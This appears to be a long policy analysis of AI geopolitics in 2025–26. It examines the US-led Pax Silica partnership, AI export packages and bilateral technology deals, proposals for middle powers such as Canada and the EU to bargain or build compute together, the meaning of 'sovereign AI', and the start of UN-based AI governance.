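Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, explained the thinking in a January 2026 talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said that winning the AI race meant winning three races. American companies have to make the best technology. They also have to win market share, so that American-led systems become "the global default". And the country has to secure its supply chains, because a shortage of chips or minerals would slow everything else.

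Exports are part of the second race. Helberg said allies that buy American AI would "build their futures on our ecosystem". He included mobile networks in that ecosystem because most people reach AI through their phones, and he wants American partnerships to compete in 5G and 6G equipment as well as data centres.

Helberg called the private sector America's "biggest weapon" and said that companies should run the projects, much as SpaceX and Blue Origin have taken over most satellite launches from NASA. Government officials would support them by coordinating deregulation with partner countries, protecting intellectual property, speeding up shipping and negotiating preferential access to markets, starting with minerals.

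President Trump objected to global AI rules at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. In Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, he opposes "any form of robust regulation". A report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust".

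The difference matters because opposing robust regulation would also rule out strict American laws. "Globalist" fits the other evidence better. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports the remarks as a rejection of global regulation. In February, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had told a summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Trump added that the United States would not allow such regulation, but he announced no new order or law.

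Helberg argued in June that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through restriction. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that he sees innovation, entrepreneurship and investment as the surest path to widely shared prosperity. On this view, a rule that discourages building does harm everywhere the technology would have been used. The claim is hard to test because there are no binding global rules on frontier models whose harm anyone could measure.

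The administration does accept some restrictions, and objects mainly to controls that other countries would help write. At the same event, Helberg said it viewed danger "in a practical way", as threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity, and had been careful about releasing the most advanced models, to protect partners from attack. That month it had also blocked foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

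### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025 with a declaration of about a page and a half. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the text. Most of its sentences begin with phrases such as "we recognize", "we believe" and "we encourage", so it is difficult to break. The signatories do state some intentions, though:

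- to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from control by "countries or entities of concern";
- to respond together to dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices, and to state-backed overcapacity;
- to cooperate on screening foreign investment;
- to build and use only "trusted" data centres, cables and communications systems.

In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and electricity to chips, models and applications. This access is the main attraction for most members because the United States controls so much of the upper part of the stack, but the word "endeavor" leaves Washington free to refuse it.

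The declaration does not name China, but several phrases clearly refer to it. A softer version on a Lithuanian government website, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, removes most of them. It changes "coercive dependencies" to "excessive" ones, drops the description of overcapacity as "state-backed", and omits the countries of concern and the tribute to President Trump. One would expect such changes from governments that wanted to join without antagonizing Beijing. Helberg told the Hudson audience that Pax Silica was "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy", although he also complained at length about Chinese export controls and dumping.

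Speaking at CSIS, another Washington think tank, Helberg said members' contributions include Singapore's 10% of world semiconductor production and Japan's robotics industry. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) adds British and Israeli chip design and Swedish 5G equipment. Helberg estimated that the first nine members had about 76% of the world's chipmaking capacity. That figure is hard to reach without counting Taiwan, which takes part but has not signed.

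This looks like a division of labour based on comparative advantage. Bean describes it this way in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay for the think tank ORF America, with the United States as the hub and each partner contributing its own strength. Some of Helberg's plans conflict with this. He regretted that American companies had specialised and outsourced so much, and wanted them to take charge of their whole supply chain. He also wanted foreign investors to help build factories "right here in the US". If that succeeded, some partners would be paying to move their own speciality to America.

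### How the membership grew

Sources disagree about the size of Pax Silica, partly because some count governments that attended the launch without signing. The Atlantic Council gives eleven signatories in December 2025, and NE Global includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven, which is more convincing because adding the Emirates and Qatar, which signed in January, gives the nine that Helberg's hosts at Hudson then counted.

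The largest expansion came at a summit in Washington in June. According to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), Helberg announced nine new parties, bringing the total to 22. The National reported a total of 24 the same day, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten new parties that week.

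| Date | Signatories | Who had joined |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 (ITIF) | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel |
| Late January 2026 | 9 (Hudson Institute) | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| 25 June 2026 | 22 (Jewish Insider) or 24 (The National) | Newcomers that week included the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama |
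| August 2026 | 25 (ITIF) | |

The Dutch signature was a considerable success, since the Netherlands is home to ASML and had resisted repeated American requests to join. The European Commission signed for the EU as a whole, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the step as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had shortly before adopted a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's own semiconductor supply, so the EU was evidently trying to depend less on the American supply chain it was joining.

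### The AI Opportunity statement

At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity statement. It is the administration's closest equivalent to an international text on AI policy. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and want venture capital to move more easily between their countries. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". The word "trusted" appears six times in the statement, and "risk" does not appear.

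The signatories only "aim to champion" a pro-growth regulatory environment, and a government could sign without repealing anything. MLex overstated the text when it summarised it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The number of signatures therefore shows that many countries want American investment and technology, but it is much weaker evidence that they share Washington's opposition to rules.

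### A test case in Panama

Helberg wants Pax Silica to produce working projects, and the clearest early example is Pax Pass, a system for shipping AI goods through Panama. It would verify approved shippers' cargo and use AI to assess its risks, so that chips and other valuable parts spend less time waiting in port. According to Bean, a second phase would extend it to India, parts of Latin America and countries outside the partnership such as Indonesia. Real-time tracking could also help officials notice when controlled chips or minerals go somewhere they shouldn't.

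So the project would serve both trade and enforcement, though a developing country might prefer the trade. It also fits Helberg's conclusion in March that a secure chip factory isn't enough, because ports, cables and shipping lanes can become battlefields too. He drew that lesson from the war with Iran, which had stopped ships in the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks.

The funding for Pax Pass is less clear. Jewish Insider reported in June that the United States had committed $50 million. Bean describes the money as a request to Congress and puts it at $50 billion, which must be a slip given the project's size. Pax Pass was still a plan on 3 December, six months after its announcement, when Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) listed the $50 million project and a proposed $250 million fund among the commitments with open questions about financing, implementation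 and monitoring.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments went further. They signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which is about protecting technology and infrastructure. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes its five working groups. They cover:

1. policies that encourage innovation;
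2. the adoption of AI in strategic sectors;
3. the security of production chains;
4. secure hubs for investment and supply;
5. the resilience of technological infrastructure.

The declaration also defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure its members want to protect. The technologies include software, materials, components, knowledge and production processes whose transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. The infrastructure covers energy, transport, communications, logistics and the digital platforms that supply chains need.

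Helberg had said in January that definitions were among the first things the group needed. He argued that if members are going to integrate their supply chains, none of them should suddenly discover that a foreign military has bought a partner's biggest port. Members can hardly agree to prevent that until they agree on what counts as critical, which took them ten months. The declaration imposes no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, so any restriction still depends on each government.

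*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: India and the nine members from January, which are the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Britain was the only European signatory, and the expected signatures from the rest of Europe do not seem to have followed. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted the United States and nine partners on 25 November, as did Bureaucracy Times on 3 December. Both were describing the original signing, so they could have missed a quiet addition, but a German or Dutch signature would probably have made news.

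Fewer than half the members of Pax Silica have signed its most specific text on protecting technology. The most serious absence is the Netherlands, because ASML is based there. European governments were willing to sign a general declaration in June, but the November text called for closer alignment on security. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the supply chain.

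### Exporting the whole stack

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to promote sales abroad. Under the program, which the Commerce Department manages, groups of companies propose packages for a particular country or region. Each package contains chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. If the government selects a package, the companies can get help from federal lending, insurance and investment agencies. They still need licences for any chips that fall under export controls.

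A buyer gets a working system from suppliers that have already agreed to work together, instead of assembling one from a dozen vendors. Huawei and other Chinese companies have long sold telecommunications equipment in a similar way, often with state loans. The American companies get customers who may find it expensive to switch later, which turns exports into lasting influence.

Pax Silica members get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. Some companies had advised the Commerce Department to let trusted foreign suppliers join the groups that sell these products, but the Atlantic Council found that non-American firms appeared to be ineligible. In February 2026 Kratsios announced a National Champions Initiative to integrate partner countries' companies into the American stack. The department's guidance in March did not mention the initiative.

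This is hard to reconcile with the promise of joint exports made three months later in the AI Opportunity statement. A South Korean company that makes memory for American AI processors benefits indirectly from the programme, because Nvidia buys more of its chips. A Korean cloud company or model developer has less to gain and may lose customers at home.

### The bilateral deals

The United States has also made technology agreements with individual allies. The first Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum that Britain signed in September 2025, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. On AI, the two governments offered each other similar things, including joint research, shared scientific data and closer cooperation between their testing institutes. The memorandum is not legally binding. Most of the money came from companies, which announced £31 billion of investment in Britain at the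 time, more than two thirds of it from Microsoft.

In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal because it was unhappy with Britain's progress on trade issues such as food standards and the tax on digital services. The memorandum had linked its operation to progress on a wider trade agreement, so Britain had little basis for objecting. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, which is the kind of work the deal envisaged. But they had been cooperating since 2024 and would probably have run the tests without the deal.

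Japan and South Korea signed similar memoranda in October 2025, promising to promote AI exports together. In separate trade agreements, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs. Only part of this investment concerns AI. The first three Japanese projects, announced in February 2026 and worth about $36 billion, were a gas-fired power station in Ohio, an oil export terminal in Texas and a synthetic diamond factory in Georgia. The power station could supply data centres, but all three projects are American assets that Japan is helping to finance, and they add nothing to Japan's own computing capacity.

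In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of it. According to press reports, the Emirates planned to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In exchange, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to tighten their controls to keep American technology from leaking to third countries.

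Shipping the chips still required export licences. The Commerce Department did not authorise G42 to buy any until November 2025, when it approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, on condition that G42 met security and reporting requirements. This was about a third of G42's reported share for a single year. The first 200 megawatts of the campus, 4% of the total, were due in 2026.

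Political cooperation moved faster. The Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026 and were among the ten that signed in San Francisco. In March, during the Iran war, Helberg said that the joint work on AI had become "even more meaningful". The licence, which American officials grant under American law, is still the binding part of the arrangement. The Emirates received something valuable and specific, on terms that the United States can tighten later.

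### Are the agreements too light?

Critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Bean, who supports the initiative, lists these complaints along with the absence of Canada and Mexico, and accepts that it has produced "few tangible outcomes". The Atlantic Council found that Australia and India cannot provide all the minerals the members need, and recommended a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine these minerals. Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan have since joined, which helps, but Brazil, Peru, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have not. The Atlantic Council also wants the members to make it easier for skilled workers to move between them, because new plants cannot run without engineers and operators.

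Supporters answer that light commitments let a group form quickly and learn from its projects. The record supports the claim about speed. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, and no parliament had to ratify a treaty. Helberg told Jewish Insider that it was the first time Israel and Qatar had signed the same document, which they would have been much less likely to do if it had contained military obligations.

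The approach also repaired some relationships. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, and India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates resented being placed in the second. All three have now signed both the original declaration and the San Francisco one, which suggests that they responded better to being invited to contribute than to being ranked.

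Much less evidence supports the second half of the reply, that a light agreement leads to projects. Bean suggested a fair test, which is whether the group has some concrete investments, contracts to buy minerals, construction sites or money from Congress by its first anniversary in December 2026. The group has announced many projects, including a school for manufacturing leaders with Stanford University, a mineral security zone in Kazakhstan, and a fund that would draw on SoftBank and the state investors of Singapore and the Emirates. But announcing a project is easy for a government, and by early December the American money for the Panama scheme was still in question.

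Projects also need the consent of people who did not sign the declaration. In the Philippines, the partnership plans a technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the hub as the ten governments met in San Francisco. Quick agreements between governments may have only postponed this dispute.

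### Does it make partners dependent?

In a speech reported in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, Helberg warned that "dependency is vulnerability" and said the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them. He was arguing against reliance on China, but the warning is also his critics' best argument. A country that runs its public services on American models, clouds and chips is also dependent and, by Helberg's reasoning, vulnerable.

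His answer is that partners grow stronger by using American technology. He told the *Financial Times* in June that Israel and the Emirates had built successful technology sectors with it and "punch far above their weight". They show what is possible, but both had unusual advantages. Israel has a long-established chip design industry, and the Emirates have enormous wealth to invest. A country with neither that buys a finished package from a group of American companies may learn much less from it.

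Europe's position is in between. It has ASML, which the United States badly needs, but the Elcano Royal Institute argues that Europe bargains poorly because it has no cohesive industrial policy for semiconductors, and that a fragmented Europe suits American strategy. Pax Silica combines one general declaration with many bilateral deals, so each European government can end up negotiating alone with a much larger partner.

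How worrying this is depends largely on how the United States treats its partners, and the signals have been mixed. Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* (2026) notes that when Helberg defended Pax Silica before a House committee in February, the administration was also imposing tariffs on allies and making territorial claims on Greenland and Canada. In a leaked letter in August, the State Department told partners to choose between American and Chinese initiatives, which made membership more demanding than the declaration had suggested. Partners can accept a loose agreement when they are free to make others, but they will reasonably want firmer promises if they have to give up their alternatives.

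Even the export strategy needs some common rules. The Atlantic Council notes that American AI products have to comply with each buyer's regulations, and proposes that Pax Silica members develop shared standards so that a product approved in one country is ready for the others. Companies selling in Germany, for example, still have to comply with the AI Act. If the United States does not help write common standards, its exporters will have to meet the ones their customers write.

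## The case for middle powers acting together

A country that relies on American AI has little say over the terms of its access, and relying on Chinese AI would bring the same problem. Supporters of cooperation want middle powers to pool their resources so that neither Washington nor Beijing can dictate those terms. These states could bargain jointly for access to American models, build data centres and models together, or coordinate their regulation and purchasing. The plans range in cost from almost nothing to half a trillion dollars.

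### Mark Carney's argument

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known appeal for such cooperation at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. In the published text, *The Old Order is Not Coming Back* (2026), he describes a world in which nothing restrains the great powers, but says that middle powers like Canada "aren't powerless". He did not want countries to have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), the method is "variable geometry", or forming a different coalition for each issue.

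Canada has its own reasons for wanting middle powers to act together. Its researchers did much of the early work on the methods behind today's AI models, but American companies bought the resulting ventures, hired the researchers and turned the ideas into products. Canada is also in a trade war with the United States, and it lost access to Anthropic's newest models under the June 2026 export order.

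Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) argues that the gap between Carney's speech and actual cooperation showed within weeks, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran without consulting NATO allies. But a war is weak evidence about whether countries can share a data centre. Newman's *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) raises the more relevant problem that private firms, rather than states, are writing the rules of the AI era. If so, a coalition that reached a deal with the White House would still need one with Nvidia, Google and Anthropic.

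### Bargaining jointly with Washington

Joint bargaining needs the least money because it uses assets the members already have. *The Future's Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, builds on Judith Dada's sketch in *The Economist* of what each country could bring. The Netherlands would contribute ASML's lithography machines, South Korea high-bandwidth memory, Japan chipmaking equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. Together they would negotiate for access to American frontier models.

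Each government would keep control of its own asset, so the cost of withholding one would fall mainly on the member that withheld it. If the Netherlands held back lithography machines, ASML would lose the sales while every member shared the benefit. A serious agreement would probably need a way to compensate the Dutch, but guywj does not discuss one.

ASML's position has given the Netherlands almost no bargaining power so far, as guywj admits, because the United States can retaliate in security, finance and trade. A group of countries might withstand more pressure than one can. A group that held together but still failed to get access could use the same organisation to build a model. If the group fell apart, its members would have learned, with little lost, that they could not rely on one another.

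The research group Forethought has a more ambitious plan. Middle powers would first insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and preserve as much economic and military leverage as they could while AI improved. They would then use that leverage to ensure that any superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, refused to help the United States or China disempower them. The obvious threat is to turn to China if the United States rejects their demands, but this would be awkward for the many middle powers that have joined Pax Silica. The later stage would also require a reliable way to check what a model will refuse to do, which researchers do not yet have.

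### Building shared compute and models

Think7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7, wants countries to develop frontier models together. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, sets out its proposals. Like-minded economies would pool their computing capacity, talent, data and governance. They would start with a shared cluster of chips for public-interest research and move on to larger projects once they had some experience and trusted each other. A G7 research visa and joint appointments would help scientists move between countries. The G7 would also establish enforceable guarantees of access to compute, data, models and platforms, so that a supplier could not simply cut off access.

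The paper doesn't include a budget or explain how members would divide the costs or the votes. It also recommends shifting public investment towards lighter models for fields such as health and education, which would compete with a frontier project for the same money. Because the United States belongs to the G7, the guarantees would need the consent of the US government, whose decisions most worry the other members.

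Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates in *The Moonshot* (2026) that a serious attempt might cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres using 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, dividends and other payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
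| Computing capacity to use before the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy costs, grid improvements and power generation | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht claims only that the figures have the right order of magnitude, and the staff estimate looks too high in places. It includes $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers paid $5–8 million a year, who would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. The difference hardly affects the total, more than half of which is for chips and data centres. In a June interview with Reed (2026), Leicht expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would bring it to $600 billion by December.

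The original estimate averages $125 billion a year. Meta alone planned to invest that much in 2026 (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*), but in June its models still did not match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. So a budget of this size would not guarantee a frontier model.

The EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders. Leicht would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join, given their ties to the United States. Europe would bring the largest economy and tax base, Canada would bring researchers, and Canada and Australia could host data centres. Governments would pay most of the cost and own the resulting company, much as European states did with Airbus. Members would commit most of their money and infrastructure irrevocably, to discourage them from leaving. Other countries could pay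 for guaranteed access without getting a full vote.

A small group of leading researchers would run the project like a private AI company, and each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with it. Leicht hopes the project will have a first model, a few months behind the frontier, soon after the data centres start to open, and a frontier model about two years after launch. Each country's share of the funding and the location of the headquarters are still undecided.

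The project would also depend on American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell. To get them, members would have to threaten to withhold lithography machines and materials, so they would need the joint bargaining power that guywj describes just to start the project. They could not then use the same threat to demand access to American models.

Leicht rejects cheaper versions that would aim to stay a few months behind the leaders. He argues that a second-rate model will not replace the best American models if the United States keeps them to itself, and that importing those models is cheaper than building one if the United States sells them freely. Leicht nevertheless doubts that any treasury will take on so much risk. The European proposal at the core of Belfield's fallback project would have covered only about a fifth of Leicht's budget.

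Shamir suggests a more gradual approach, modelled on the Eurofighter Typhoon. Several governments would pool their purchasing to build infrastructure or capabilities that none could afford alone.

### What Canada and Europe have agreed so far

The actual projects are much smaller. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance and signed a declaration on AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the two countries will cooperate on secure computing capacity, research, commercialisation and training. In April Finland agreed to explore joining the alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026).

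Companies have gone further. Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced a partnership in April. Shamir calls it a merger, and Fortune (2026) presents it as part of a wider effort to offer alternatives to American and Chinese technology. On 29 October Carney committed the Canadian government to buying a stake in Cohere for up to C$1.6 billion. The private investors include Nvidia, the Canadian telecoms company Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

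The next day Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future at a summit in Montreal. Their *Joint Statement* (2026) promises joint work on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure", as well as data, models and software. Canada will also join the European supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). A group of Canadian foreign-policy experts had hoped the summit would outline a Middle Power Charter, inspired by the Atlantic Charter of 1941. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wanted the charter to also cover technological sovereignty and the global governance of AI.

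Canada's November budget proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology* (2026). One aim is to help smaller AI start-ups. Larger buyers are crowding them out, according to Nichols's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). By Leicht's ratios, 500 megawatts could run 250,000 to 300,000 advanced chips and would cost between $23 billion and $30 billion. That is at most a tenth of the joint project, but far larger than earlier public schemes. Denmark's national supercomputer, for example, opened in 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia chips.

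Canada's investments in AI are still far smaller than those of the leading companies. By May, Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month until 2029 to rent one cluster of chips. Canada's whole investment in Cohere would cover about one month of that rent. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly compares the C$13 billion Meta is putting into a single data centre in Alberta with the C$2 billion the Canadian government has committed to computing capacity for the country.

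Europe's plans for technological sovereignty cover more than AI. Policy Options (2026) describes EuroStack, a strategy by European academics to develop alternatives to American technology at every level from chips to cloud services. France is creating its own video-conferencing tool, and the Netherlands is developing an open-source replacement for Microsoft products in government. Both projects should be much easier than replacing a frontier model. On AI, Shamir notes that the EU had scaled down its plans for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, and repeatedly delayed its Cloud and AI Development Act.

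### Coordinating rules and purchases

Middle powers could also cooperate without building anything together. A Brookings paper recommends that governments make binding commitments to buy from one another's suppliers. A French or South Korean company would get large early customers, income that helps it raise money, and data from practical use. The commitments would apply where security and control matter more than price.

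Each middle power would spend its own budget and control its own contracts, but would sometimes pay more for a partner's product than for an American or Chinese one. Without a binding rule, every government would be tempted to favour its own companies while hoping that the others bought from those companies too. Buying from one another could create a larger market for independent suppliers, but it would not pay for a frontier model.

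The Think7 proposal on procurement is less demanding. G7 governments would buy only AI systems that met minimum standards for transparency, independent checks, compatibility with other systems, and the ability to move data to another supplier. This would help even a government that kept buying American products, since it could switch more easily if the terms got worse.

On regulation, Shamir wants middle powers to align their methods for testing models and monitoring incidents. They may not need identical laws. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies such as the UN, NATO and the African Union, and found that they were converging on goals like accountability and data protection. Turbov proposes that countries accept each other's rules when these give equivalent protection, which would take much less negotiation than a shared law.

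The difficulty is deciding what counts as equivalent. In Turbov's transparency example, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations tells people when AI affects a decision about them, while APEC relies on officials having the final say. Someone could know that an AI system had rejected their loan and still have no official to appeal to. Agreement on goals is therefore only a start. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help advance cooperation among middle powers. Britain's testing institute would be a natural place to work out which tests are equivalent.

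### Leicht's case for working with the United States

Leicht treats the joint model as a last resort and told Reed that the preferred strategy is for the United States to build frontier models while its allies supply what makes them useful. If AI designs a new medicine, someone still has to test and manufacture it. Robots and weapons need factories too. Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at this kind of work and could profit from American AI without competing against it.

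The economic argument for this is comparative advantage. Leicht adds the political argument that the United States will find it harder to cut off an ally whose contribution it needs. In an earlier essay, Leicht wrote that this contribution had to be compelling enough to stop a great power from exploiting its ally's dependence.

Countries can also host data centres in return for access to the models. American developers need the capacity. Anthropic, for example, had to tighten its usage limits for paying customers at peak hours in March 2026. Hosts would benefit from building quickly, because a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, according to a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Losing typical state tax breaks would cost only about 60% as much as the delay. A country with ordinary power prices could be a better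 partner than one with cheap power if it issues permits faster.

*The Race Worth Winning* (2026), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that middle powers can still lead in adapting AI to their economies and governments. They would need contracts that guarantee access to imported models, a valuable bottleneck somewhere in the economy, and ways to support citizens whose income from work falls. It warns them against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives".

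### The case for independent capability

Partners that are indispensable today may not remain so. Leicht concedes that the United States would still have more leverage than its partners and an incentive to rebuild their industries in America. Helberg's plans for American supply chains make this a practical concern.

Hosting data centres may also protect a country less than it seems. A reader's comment on Shamir's article points out that the June order applied even to foreign employees inside American labs. The order bound the company regardless of where its servers were, so Europe could host all of Anthropic's computers and still lose access. Hosting would give Anthropic a stronger reason to lobby against such an order, but the US government would still make the decision.

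Shamir therefore wants Europe to develop its own models and chips while also building relationships with American companies, because relying on either approach alone is too risky. The need is greatest in cybersecurity. The EU got access to Anthropic's Mythos model about two months after the first American organisations, which used that time to find and fix weaknesses in their software. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Canada did not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers" across the border. The Council notes that computing capacity Canada owns is harder for foreigners to restrict, but it will be smaller and probably more expensive, and it leaves less money to help businesses adopt AI.

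Leicht's argument against a second-rate model is too stark. Access could fail for only a few weeks, or only for some models, and a slightly older domestic model could keep a ministry or hospital running until it returned. Leicht accepts that such models have their uses, and would encourage them if ordinary economic policy could produce them, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. A modest capability is worth having as insurance, but neither Canada nor Europe is spending enough to reach the frontier.

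### When "sovereign AI" leaves dependence in place

The value of that insurance depends on who controls the technology. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, defines sovereign AI as a national policy of developing, deploying and controlling models, infrastructure and data domestically. Others use the term more loosely. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, counts specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with a superpower as "sovereign AI" strategies.

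In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) describe a market in which foreign companies sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, and worry that the sellers will decide what sovereignty means. They compare this market with the oil concessions of the twentieth-century Middle East, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights to land and a great deal of control in countries that were formally sovereign.

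The comparison is imperfect, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies paid for a resource the country already had, whereas AI companies offer to bring the resource with them. But AI companies can also take something away, such as valuable data. Yew and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much technology a project actually transfers to the buyer and tracing what happens to the data.

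Many early national models depended on American suppliers. Singapore spent about $52 million on SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The government trained it on Amazon's cloud with Nvidia chips and built the second version on Meta's Llama. Taiwan also used Llama. Japan's Fugaku-LLM was a rare exception because it ran on processors designed by Fujitsu.

These projects still benefited their owners. The first SEA-LION was better than GPT-4 at recognising the emotional tone of text in the region's languages, although GPT-4 was much stronger overall. Singapore can also keep using an open model it has already downloaded, even if Meta stops releasing new ones, whereas the supplier of a cloud service can switch it off immediately. Chips that a country owns fall in between, since they keep working but the country may be unable to replace them.

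The planned campus in Abu Dhabi has little protection of this kind, because it depends on American operators and export licences. Cohere is in a stronger position as a Canadian company with the Canadian government as an investor. But to train much larger models, it would need many more chips, and the leading supplier is Nvidia, which is also one of its investors.

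## The case for rules open to every state

Middle powers can bargain because the United States and China want something from them. Most countries have no chip industry, frontier developer or large market to bargain with, and the coalitions proposed so far would give them little part in writing the rules. Supporters of open rules want every state to take part, and the United Nations and China both offer a forum that any country can join. No single country leads the UN's forum, whereas China proposed its own forum, drew up the plans for it and will host its headquarters.

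### Legitimacy and reach

AI affects jobs, public debate and security in countries that had no part in developing it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the issue was one of power, or "who gets to shape, oversee and benefit from AI". According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he added that most states had had little say in technologies that would shape their futures. Ryan also uses this argument from legitimacy against a closed coalition of democracies. Open rules also have a practical advantage, because no coalition can force nearly 200 governments to apply rules they dislike, and a government is more likely to apply a rule it helped to write.

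One argument for including every state is that leaving some out weakens protection against AI risks. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, including people in countries that do nothing to restrict dangerous uses. A government not bound by the rules also has no duty to tell others when a model fails. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres argued at a summit in Barbados, the day before his Security Council speech, that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another.

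How many countries the rules reach matters more for some dangers than for others. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers, so rules that applied only in those two countries would cover most frontier training. Adding Lesotho or Dominica would hardly change that. But fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks can start and do harm almost anywhere. Reach is therefore a good reason for worldwide rules on how people use AI and how governments report incidents, but a weaker one for rules on training. The argument from legitimacy supports both kinds of rules.

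### The UN's panel and Dialogue

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact and promised in it to create a scientific panel on AI and start a dialogue about governing it. Eleven months later they settled the details in a General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which they adopted without a vote.

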